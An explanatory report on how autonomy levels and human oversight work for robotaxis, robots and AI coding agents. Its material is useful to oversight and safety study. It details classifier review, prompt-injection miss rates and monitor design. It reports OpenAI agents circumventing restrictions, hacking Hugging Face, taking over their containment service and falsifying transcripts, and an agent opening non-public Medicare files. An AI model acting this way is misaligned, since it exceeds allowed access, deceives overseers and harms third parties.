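According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars can handle a dark traffic light by themselves by treating it as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many requested confirmation within a short time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

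This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical case, 30 people each need 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, no lasting backlog forms. If a power cut doubles the requests to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will get no answer for almost seven minutes, even though the staff work as fast as before and signals still travel almost instantly.

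Waymo had set up the confirmation checks as a precaution when it was starting out. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but not when so many cars needed an answer at once. The IMO code addresses a similar problem at sea. A government that has approved a remote centre to control one ship may need to review that approval when the centre adds a second.

Slow answers may not have been the only cause of the jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have had a poor link or none. Waymo mentioned only the backlog, and did not say how many requests there were, how long the delays lasted or how many cars were affected. Its account is therefore good evidence that slow answers contributed to the jams, but not that they explain every stationary car.

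Extra staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car without a connection. A car that can decide by itself copes with both problems, and Waymo's choice was closer to this. It announced an update that gives the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can "more decisively" cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. In effect, a car may act at a higher autonomy level during a confirmed power cut. Waymo said it was refining the confirmation checks but did not mention abolishing them.

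During the power cut, the company also suspended its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. A car that stops where it is may protect its passenger but block an ambulance. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might need to move particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may be unable to work out that order.

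A fallback state can therefore be safe for one vehicle and dangerous for a fleet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, arguing that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage mobile networks and block roads at once, and every car might then need help when the fewest people could give it.

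### Choosing what silence should mean

When a system gets no reply, its autonomy level should fall if it can stop safely and its next action could do lasting harm. For example, a robot drilling into a rock sample can withdraw the drill and wait for days. If stopping would cause lasting harm, as during a flyby, the level must rise.

Many machines need more autonomy for a short time after the link fails, then less. A remotely driven car that loses its link halfway across a junction should finish crossing by itself, then find somewhere to park and stay there. The designer can limit the extra permission to finishing the manoeuvre or reaching a safe place, so that the car doesn't continue its journey unsupervised.

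The right autonomy level can also change as the silence continues. A ship that can safely sail on for an hour without contact may be heading into a storm by the third day, so its permission to continue should expire or depend on fresh information from its own sensors. A robot that was right to stop at first may eventually need permission to move to a charging point.

All this assumes the link fails by accident. An attacker who can jam the signal can choose when the pre-authorised change happens, so average harm is no longer a good guide to which rule is better. Suppose continuing without supervision does 50 units of harm at one place in 100 and none at the others, while stopping does 2 units anywhere. If the link fails at random, continuing does 0.5 units of harm on average and is the better rule. But an attacker would jam the signal at the dangerous place, where continuing does 50 units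 of harm.

The designer can address this by making the rule depend on where the machine is. If the machine stops at the dangerous place and continues everywhere else, an attacker can cause a harm of at most 2, and random failures cause an average harm of only 0.02. But this works only if the designer knows which places are dangerous and the machine can tell where it is. An attacker who can also fake the machine's position signal could defeat the rule.

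If taxis stop whenever they lose contact, anyone who can jam the fleet can block a city. Letting each car reach the kerb by itself would make the attack less harmful, though the cars would still be out of service. With weapons, the greater danger is letting them choose new targets when contact is lost, because an enemy could then remove human control by jamming them. But weapons that can't do this are less useful when jammed, which gives armed forces a reason to want more autonomy.

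The robot's own goals can create a similar problem. If a robot gains freedom whenever it loses contact, and that freedom would help it achieve its goals, its best plan may be to drive behind a thick wall that blocks the signal. This is another form of the incentive to bypass human control, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied. The designer can remove much of this incentive by letting the robot use the extra freedom only to restore contact or reach a fallback state.

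When the signal comes back, the machine also needs to check who is sending it. An attacker could jam the real operator's signal and then send a convincing message that supervision has resumed. Authentication can show that a message came from the right console, but not who is using it. If the machine can wait safely, it should stay in its fallback state until an operator has proved their identity and seen its current situation. A machine that needs help urgently may have to accept orders after fewer checks, so its designer might restrict those orders to ones that would do little harm if they came from an impostor.

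## How software agents' permissions are raised and lowered

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run software on someone's computer. Its questions reach the user almost instantly, since the user is often at the same machine. But the agent may need dozens of decisions an hour, and the user may be in a meeting or have gone home, so developers have given these agents a software version of the mode button on the inspection robot's console.

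The main control is the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. For any other action, the software shows an approval prompt, which describes the action and lets the user allow or refuse it.

### Modes, limits and locks

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes. The table is based on the documentation that Anthropic had published by November 2026.

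| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run commands that change nothing |
| Plan | Research and write a plan, but edit nothing until the user approves it |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the project folder |
| Auto | Most things, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or has it in advance; the software refuses the rest |
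| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, has two permission settings. The first is a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. According to OpenAI, the sandbox can make the agent read-only, let it work within one folder, or be turned off. The second is an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for permission: before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never.

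The sandbox limits what the agent can do, and the approval policy limits what it is permitted to do. KAoS makes the same distinction for robots. A prompt protects the user only if they read it, but the sandbox works either way because the operating system enforces it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default.

Users can also write rules that allow particular commands, block them, or require a prompt. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a command applies in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions.

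In an organisation, an administrator can lock some of these settings. OpenAI lets administrators set defaults and requirements. Defaults determine the agent's starting autonomy level, and users can change them during a session. Requirements override every other setting, so they limit how far users can raise that level. For example, if the requirements permit only the two sandboxed settings, users cannot select full access in the interface. Administrators of Claude Code can similarly turn off auto mode and bypass mode.

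### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, running in auto mode, to tidy a project's history before a colleague reviews it. The agent proposes replacing the team's shared history with a cleaned-up version, which could erase the colleague's latest work.

Claude Code first compares the command with any rules written by the user or administrator. If none applies, it skips review for most actions that only read files or edit them in the project folder. This command does neither, so it goes to the classifier, a second model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it.

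The classifier should block the command, because overwriting shared history is on its default list of dangerous actions and "tidy up" does not clearly authorise it. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method, such as saving the cleaned-up history separately. If the user still wants the original command, they have to name both the action and what it would overwrite. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

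In manual mode, the agent would ask the user to approve the same command and wait for an answer. If a script runs Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard, the software refuses any action that still needs approval. The script's author can avoid this by approving actions in advance or supplying a program to answer the requests.

Claude Code uses a time-out for one kind of command, deleting a critical folder such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal prompt for such a deletion shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software blocks the command and gives the agent alternative instructions. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately blocks any further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

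Friday, the office assistant, also had a time-out, but it made the decision itself when time ran out. Claude Code treats silence as a refusal, which suits a deletion that can wait and may be irreversible. The user can stop the countdown by pressing any key, which lets the software tell an absent user from one who is still reading the command.

The second model can also fail to answer. If the server that runs Claude Code's review returns no verdict, the software blocks the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to Codex's automated reviewer, states that the agent is told that a time-out does not prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise, an agent might abandon a harmless approach because a server was slow.

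### Who may move the level

The two products divide authority over the autonomy level in similar ways.

| Party | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User | Can raise or lower the level during a session, but can use bypass mode only after enabling it at the start | Can raise or lower it during a session, within the administrator's requirements |
| Administrator | Can rule out auto and bypass modes | Can rule out sandbox settings and approval policies |
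| Automated reviewer | Decides on single actions; repeated blocks bring back prompts | Decides on single actions; repeated refusals end the agent's turn |
| Agent | Can ask, but the reviewer should block attempts to change its own permissions | Can ask to cross the boundary, but not approve its own request |
| If the user doesn't answer | An ordinary prompt waits; an unattended run refuses | A request for the user's approval waits |

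*Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the command that lets Codex users change permissions partway through a session. In Claude Code, users can raise the level while answering a prompt, because one option approves the command and switches to auto mode. Someone tired of prompts can therefore remove most future ones with the same keystroke that answers the current one.

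Claude Code's terminal also has a key that steps through the modes in order. A user who has enabled both bypass and auto modes passes through bypass on the way to auto. If the agent is showing a plan for approval, pressing the key approves it and the agent starts editing. The key's effect depends on a state that the user may have misread, as with a rover's "change mode" button.

Administrators may need to lower the autonomy level of an agent that is already running. In earlier versions of Claude Code, turning off auto mode did not affect sessions already using it. The change now takes effect in a running session when the new setting arrives, which matters more for an agent that works overnight than for one that works for a minute.

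Claude Code also restricts which files can raise its autonomy level. A settings file inside a project cannot start the agent in auto or bypass mode. Otherwise, someone who downloaded a stranger's project might give the agent more freedom without realising it.

### How people use the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. It compares human interruptions with the agent's questions across 500,000 interactive sessions. A separate sample contains 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

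In the study, experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often per turn. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

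Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. People also interrupt for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

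The agent also lowered its own autonomy level by stopping to ask the user questions. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Either the agent or a person could therefore return a decision to the human, but only people could grant the agent more freedom. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

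The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In the sample of other companies' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving each step is less practical.

These figures come from one developer, which sells the product and used its own model to classify the data. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from checking the sessions by hand, and outsiders cannot check them at all. Nearly half of the actions in the second sample involved software engineering, where users can often undo a mistake, so the same habits might be riskier in a hospital or a bank.

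The comparison between newer and experienced users also does not establish that experience makes people more comfortable with automatic approval. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months may have been more comfortable with it from the start. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations. The study predates auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, so it describes a choice between having a human approve actions and having no review at all.

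### When a second model answers

With automated approval, another model answers requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with automated approval than with manual approval. In the paper's illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need to cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer model approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and asks the user about the other three.

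If each answer took 20 seconds, a person would spend four hours on the 720 requests and only a minute on the three remaining ones. The project could save even more time, since an agent that asks at midnight might otherwise wait until morning.

The reviewer has to avoid being persuaded by the agent it is checking. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an original design in which the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot argue that an action is safe, and hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly, but the classifier may not know where the agent got a piece of information. Codex's reviewer receives more of the conversation, including the results of earlier actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

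Both companies published error rates in spring 2026. In the table, "overeager" actions are those that go beyond what the user authorised. Prompt injection means hiding instructions for the agent in material it will read.

| Product | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
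| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7%, or 9.8% with deletion and tampering included |

The companies used different tests, so the table cannot show which reviewer is better. The 17% figure is the most worrying because it comes from real mistakes by an agent trying to help. However, it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

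Anthropic, the developer, could have chosen a lower miss rate for its classifier but accepted more danger in exchange for fewer interruptions. The classifier's quick first check missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check reviews whatever the first one blocks, which reduces the false alarms to 0.4% but lets more of the overeager actions through.

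Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

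This is strong evidence that people become careless when they have to approve a long series of mostly harmless commands. It is weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, because the testers worked in a special environment where they had little to lose. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the results, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking users for approval constantly works badly. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

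A lower miss rate also does not guarantee less harm overall. The testers missed about eight times the share of dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If automated approval increased the use of agents so much that they proposed eight times as many dangerous commands, about the same number would get through as before.

People might exercise better judgement if agents asked them fewer, more important questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of ordinary permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Users probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the higher rate suggests that people think before approving when a question requires a real decision.

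### Why authority moves with the work

OpenAI describes its reviewer as a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same boundaries. The agent itself gains no new permissions, but in the illustration humans make three decisions instead of 720, so the agent and reviewer together have a higher autonomy level.

The right to approve also passes to whoever writes the reviewer's policy. The developer writes the default policy, and users and administrators can change parts of it. In Codex, an organisation's policy takes precedence over the user's. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of refusal. Claude Code also has blocks that a user's message cannot lift. To run an action blocked this way, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.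 The user keeps final authority here because they can switch the reviewer off, unless an administrator has removed that right.

The reviewing classifier must also infer what the user meant. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a classifier may mistake a request to clean up a proposed change for permission to overwrite shared history. A person answering a permission prompt may decide carelessly, but does not have to guess whether they have already agreed.

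An instruction in conversation can limit the agent too. If a user writes "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared copy), the classifier should block any attempt until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so if the software shortens a long conversation to save space, the restriction can disappear without anyone lifting it. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything the agent must never do.

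### When the developer changes the level

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen a default could keep it, and anyone could switch back to manual mode. For users who had never chosen a default, the agent's autonomy level rose unless they opted out. In terms of the four rights, Anthropic proposed the change and carried it out, and these users could veto it, but Anthropic did not need their approval.

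OpenAI used the same kind of authority to lower a model's autonomy level. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. While staff were using it under monitoring, it began taking unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. It sometimes kept looking for a way past a restriction where older models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused all internal access to the model, which took the decision away from individual users.

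Approving single actions had not been enough, because a series of steps that each look harmless can lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can lower the autonomy level by pausing the session and alerting the user. The level rises again only if the user examines the work and decides that the session should continue.

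OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access to the model under monitoring. In its account of 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since restoring access.

The account shows that a developer can withdraw a model and bring it back at a lower autonomy level, and it gives a plausible reason for monitoring whole sessions. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, and the model might not have repeated its earlier behaviour even without the safeguards. The same company also ran the model, designed the test, judged the severity of the failures and decided that access could resume.

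### Levels and certificates from outside

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes giving an outside body some of the authority over an agent's autonomy level. It treats this level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
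| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, with either taking over parts of the task |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only when the agent is stuck or reaches a point that needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency |

Products are easier to compare by these roles than by mode names, because the roles describe what a person still has to do. But a user can move through several roles in one session. A Claude Code user may be a consultant while discussing a plan and an approver while checking commands. In auto mode the user is close to an observer, although prompts return after repeated blocks. The scale also has no separate role for a second model that approves actions for the user.

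Under the proposal, a third party would evaluate an agent and issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular technical design and setting, so an agent might be allowed to operate at level 5 in an isolated test environment but only at level 4 on a company's live database. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure an agent's level by finding the least human involvement it needs to perform a set of tasks well enough.

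A coding agent would be hard to certify because its design changes often. Claude Code's permissions documentation alone lists changes in more than a dozen versions, including changes to what the classifier blocks and what happens when nobody answers. Users and administrators can also alter the rules. The certifier would have to decide which changes require a new evaluation, and might learn little about one configuration by testing another.

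A certificate that sets only a maximum autonomy level would not slow a withdrawal like OpenAI's, since a developer could still lower the level without asking anyone. If the developer wanted to raise the level again beyond that maximum, someone else would have to agree that the agent was ready.

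## Why delay works differently in software oversight

The right to lower a software agent's autonomy level is useful only if the user, administrator or outside certifier who holds it acts in time. With a robot on Mars, signal travel often causes most of the delay. If a message takes 40 minutes to travel both ways and the controllers need 10 minutes to decide, the signal accounts for 80% of the delay. A coding agent's question might reach its reviewer in a tenth of a second but go unanswered for five minutes. Nearly all of that delay is the time the reviewer takes to notice the question, understand what the agent is doing and answer.

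Mission planners can shorten the communication delay with a robot by moving its operator closer, for instance from Earth into orbit around Mars. A faster network would not help a coding agent, because its reviewer can answer sooner only by watching more closely, getting a clearer explanation or having fewer questions to deal with.

### Actions per oversight delay

Five minutes is a short delay for a rover and a long one for a program that can run a command every few seconds. To compare them, a designer can count the actions that a system takes during one delay:

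actions per delay = (signal travel time + time to notice, understand and answer) ÷ time per action

Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and its reviewer takes 5 minutes to respond. The agent takes 150 actions before the response arrives. A rover that drives at 0.05 metres per second in one-metre moves makes 60 moves during a 20-minute round trip. By this measure, the reviewer has less control over the agent than Earth has over the rover, even if the reviewer is at the same computer.

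The 150 actions do not all matter equally. If only one in 50 changes anything outside the agent's own project, the reviewer has to worry about three of them. The count also applies only if the agent keeps working during the delay. An agent that stops to wait takes no actions but loses five minutes.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, including preparations on other companies' computers. That is one action every 22 seconds on average, or about 14 in five minutes. The rate was probably higher at busy times, and investigators did not recover every action.

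### Several agents and one reviewer

The delay grows when agents share a reviewer. Suppose that each agent asks one question an hour and that the reviewer needs five minutes on average to answer, so they can handle 12 questions an hour. If the questions arrive at random, the review times vary randomly and the agents carry on working while they wait, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from question to answer:

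average delay in minutes = 60 ÷ (12 − number of agents)

If the agents instead stop until they get an answer, they ask fewer questions when the reviewer is busy, which limits the length of the queue. The table compares the two cases, again with one action every 2 seconds.

| Agents | Average delay if agents carry on | Actions per agent during the delay | Average delay if agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
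| 1 | 5.5 min | 164 | 5 min |
| 6 | 10 min | 300 | 7.6 min |
| 9 | 20 min | 600 | 10.4 min |
| 11 | 60 min | 1,800 | 13.1 min |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 14.9 min |

With 11 agents, the reviewer still has five spare minutes in an average hour, but the delay is 12 times as long as the review. Questions sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with so little spare time takes hours to catch up. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco formed because requests exceeded what the staff could handle, but this calculation shows that delays can become long well before requests reach that level.

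The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's speed and care stay the same. But a reviewer with a long queue may save time by approving requests without reading them properly. The delay would then look acceptable in the company's records while the oversight got worse.

### What an agent can do while it waits

The number of actions matters less if the agent can pause safely, people can undo its work, the effects stay in one place and the agent cannot change its own limits. Software agents are generally safer to pause than robots and their work is easier to undo, but their effects spread more easily and they are more likely to be able to change their own limits. There are exceptions to all four of these differences.

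Most software agents can safely pause at any moment, whereas an aircraft might crash if its controls stopped. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a live database may leave customers unable to use it, and one that stops after buying shares may leave its owner with a position that keeps losing money. Some robots, such as a rover parked on flat ground, can pause more safely than either of these agents.

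Stopping a software agent also does not stop what it has already started, whereas a rover that stops driving leaves nothing else running. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it had to shut down six running workloads that the agents had created and remove 22 administrator accounts.

People can often reverse a software agent's work because developers keep earlier versions of their files, whereas a hole that a robot drills in a rock is permanent. But some software actions can't be reversed either, such as paying a dishonest recipient or publishing a password that a stranger then reads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords and keys, but it could not undo the agents' copying of data.

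A robot's effects usually stay near its body, although a fleet of stopped taxis can block a city. A software agent can affect any computer it can reach, unless a sandbox contains it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its test from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If a reviewer had stopped one agent, the others would have kept running with everything it had shared.

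The last difference is whether the system can reach the settings that limit it. A rover cannot change its orders at mission control, but a software agent may run on the same network as the programs that restrict and record it. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a shared service meant to limit their contact with the outside world. Wijk and colleagues also examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, apparently as experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its own monitors saw.

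This difference depends more on design than on whether the system is physical. A robot whose software can rewrite its speed limit has the same weakness, while an agent is closer to the rover if its limits run on a separate computer that it cannot reach. A human's switch is useful only if the agent cannot disable it during the delay.

### How long detection took in two cases

The calculations so far measure delay from the moment an agent asks a question. If an agent does something wrong without asking, the delay also includes the time until somebody notices.

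The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network, and responders traced it to agents taking the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled the shared service, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

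The company noticed within a day that the agents had taken control of the service, so the slow part in June was understanding what had happened. The agents' aims were still hard to establish afterwards. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

Even after the final alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, at 17:37. During that time, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. A single agent acting once every 2 seconds could take about 10,000 actions in that period.

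The second case took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the later stages from emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November.

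| Stage | Date reached | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the files | 18 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Agency's security staff read the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |

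The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had since learned it was better to report an incident with partial information.

Stopping the agent sooner might not have changed much in this case, since the access apparently happened within about an hour. The delay mattered because the same weakness remained on a public website for nearly three months, and somebody with worse intentions could have found it. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and investigators found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

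Two cases are too few to show how long detection usually takes, and they exclude any incident that nobody has found. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The agents in both cases lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, so the cases are better evidence about oversight inside a developer than about an ordinary user's coding agent.

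### Approval before irreversible steps

Since a reviewer cannot approve every action, an obvious remedy is to require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. The agent then waits for approval before taking those steps, however long the delay.

Under this rule, the agent loses time waiting for approval. If one action in 50 needs approval, the agent in the earlier example works for 100 seconds, then waits 300 seconds for an answer, so it is idle three-quarters of the time. If only one action in 1,000 needs approval, it is idle about 13% of the time. The rule is therefore practical only if the list of irreversible steps is short, but a short list is more likely to omit an irreversible step.

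Robotics offers some support. The simulated car could ask for approval only before it pulled into the oncoming lane, while it could still wait safely. The same reasoning applies to an agent about to send a payment. But a robot's designer can often identify the point of no return, while a software agent may reach it through a series of steps that each look reversible. Requiring approval also helps only if the agent cannot act without it. Asking OpenAI's agents to request permission would have done little unless separate software had blocked them until they received it.

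### Budgets that expire

A budget limits how much an agent may do before a person looks at its work again. It might allow 500 actions, 50 dollars of spending or two hours of work, whichever runs out first. The agent's autonomy level then falls unless a person has renewed the budget. Unused permission also lapses, so an approval given on Monday for a small repair no longer applies on Friday, when the situation may have changed.

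A budget caps the number of actions an agent can take, even if the reviewer never answers. The agent can avoid idle time by asking for renewal early. If it can take 150 actions in the time it takes to get an answer, and its budget is 500, it should ask after 350 actions so that the answer arrives as the budget runs out. With a budget of less than 150, it would have to wait every time. The same arithmetic applies to a rover that receives orders over a slow link.

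Actions are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of harm. An agent can delete a database with one command, or put a thousand commands into one script that counts as a single action. Separate limits on money, data sent out and machines used would catch some of these cases. The budget also needs to cover all the agents together. If each of 1,200 agents had its own budget of 500 actions, they could take 600,000 between them.

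Spacecraft teams have long used a similar device, the command-loss timer. Voyager 2's timer once ran out only because its controllers were busy, but it later saved the mission. A software budget will also sometimes expire because a reviewer is away, which is acceptable if the agent can pause safely. Experience with spacecraft supports timers that run without human help, but it does not show how large a software agent's budget should be.

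### Automatic pauses

A budget pauses an agent after a set amount of work, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A monitor can instead pause it when something looks wrong, which is closer to what OpenAI adopted after the July incident. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm that the alarm is false within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

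The rule makes pausing the default when people are unsure. In June, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to keep it running. If each step took its full 30 minutes, the pause would come after an hour, and an agent acting every 2 seconds would take 1,800 actions in that time. But the agents took up to 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a pause after an hour could have prevented most of the damage.

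OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the assessment itself and already knew what to look for, and a monitor tuned on one incident may miss later ones.

False alarms are the main drawback. If a company runs 10,000 tests a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have to investigate ten harmless tests a day, perhaps at night. If they cannot keep up, they will either pause a lot of useful work or start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

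Experience with robots suggests that systems should pause automatically only where stopping is safe. Entering safe mode was acceptable for New Horizons on the way to Pluto, but not during the flyby. Software agents can usually pause with less disruption than a spacecraft, but an agent running a live service needs a fallback state that keeps the service going while the agent waits.

### Faster automated review

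Another program can review an agent's work in seconds, so people notice problems sooner. It can also help them understand what happened. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Reporting the Medicare incident had taken twelve weeks. Part of the improvement probably came from OpenAI's new policy of reporting incidents before it fully understands them.

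Automated review can be expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching past records for other incidents, according to Information Age. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their six days of work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

The reviewing program can also fail. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people, and found that these agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack,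 and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

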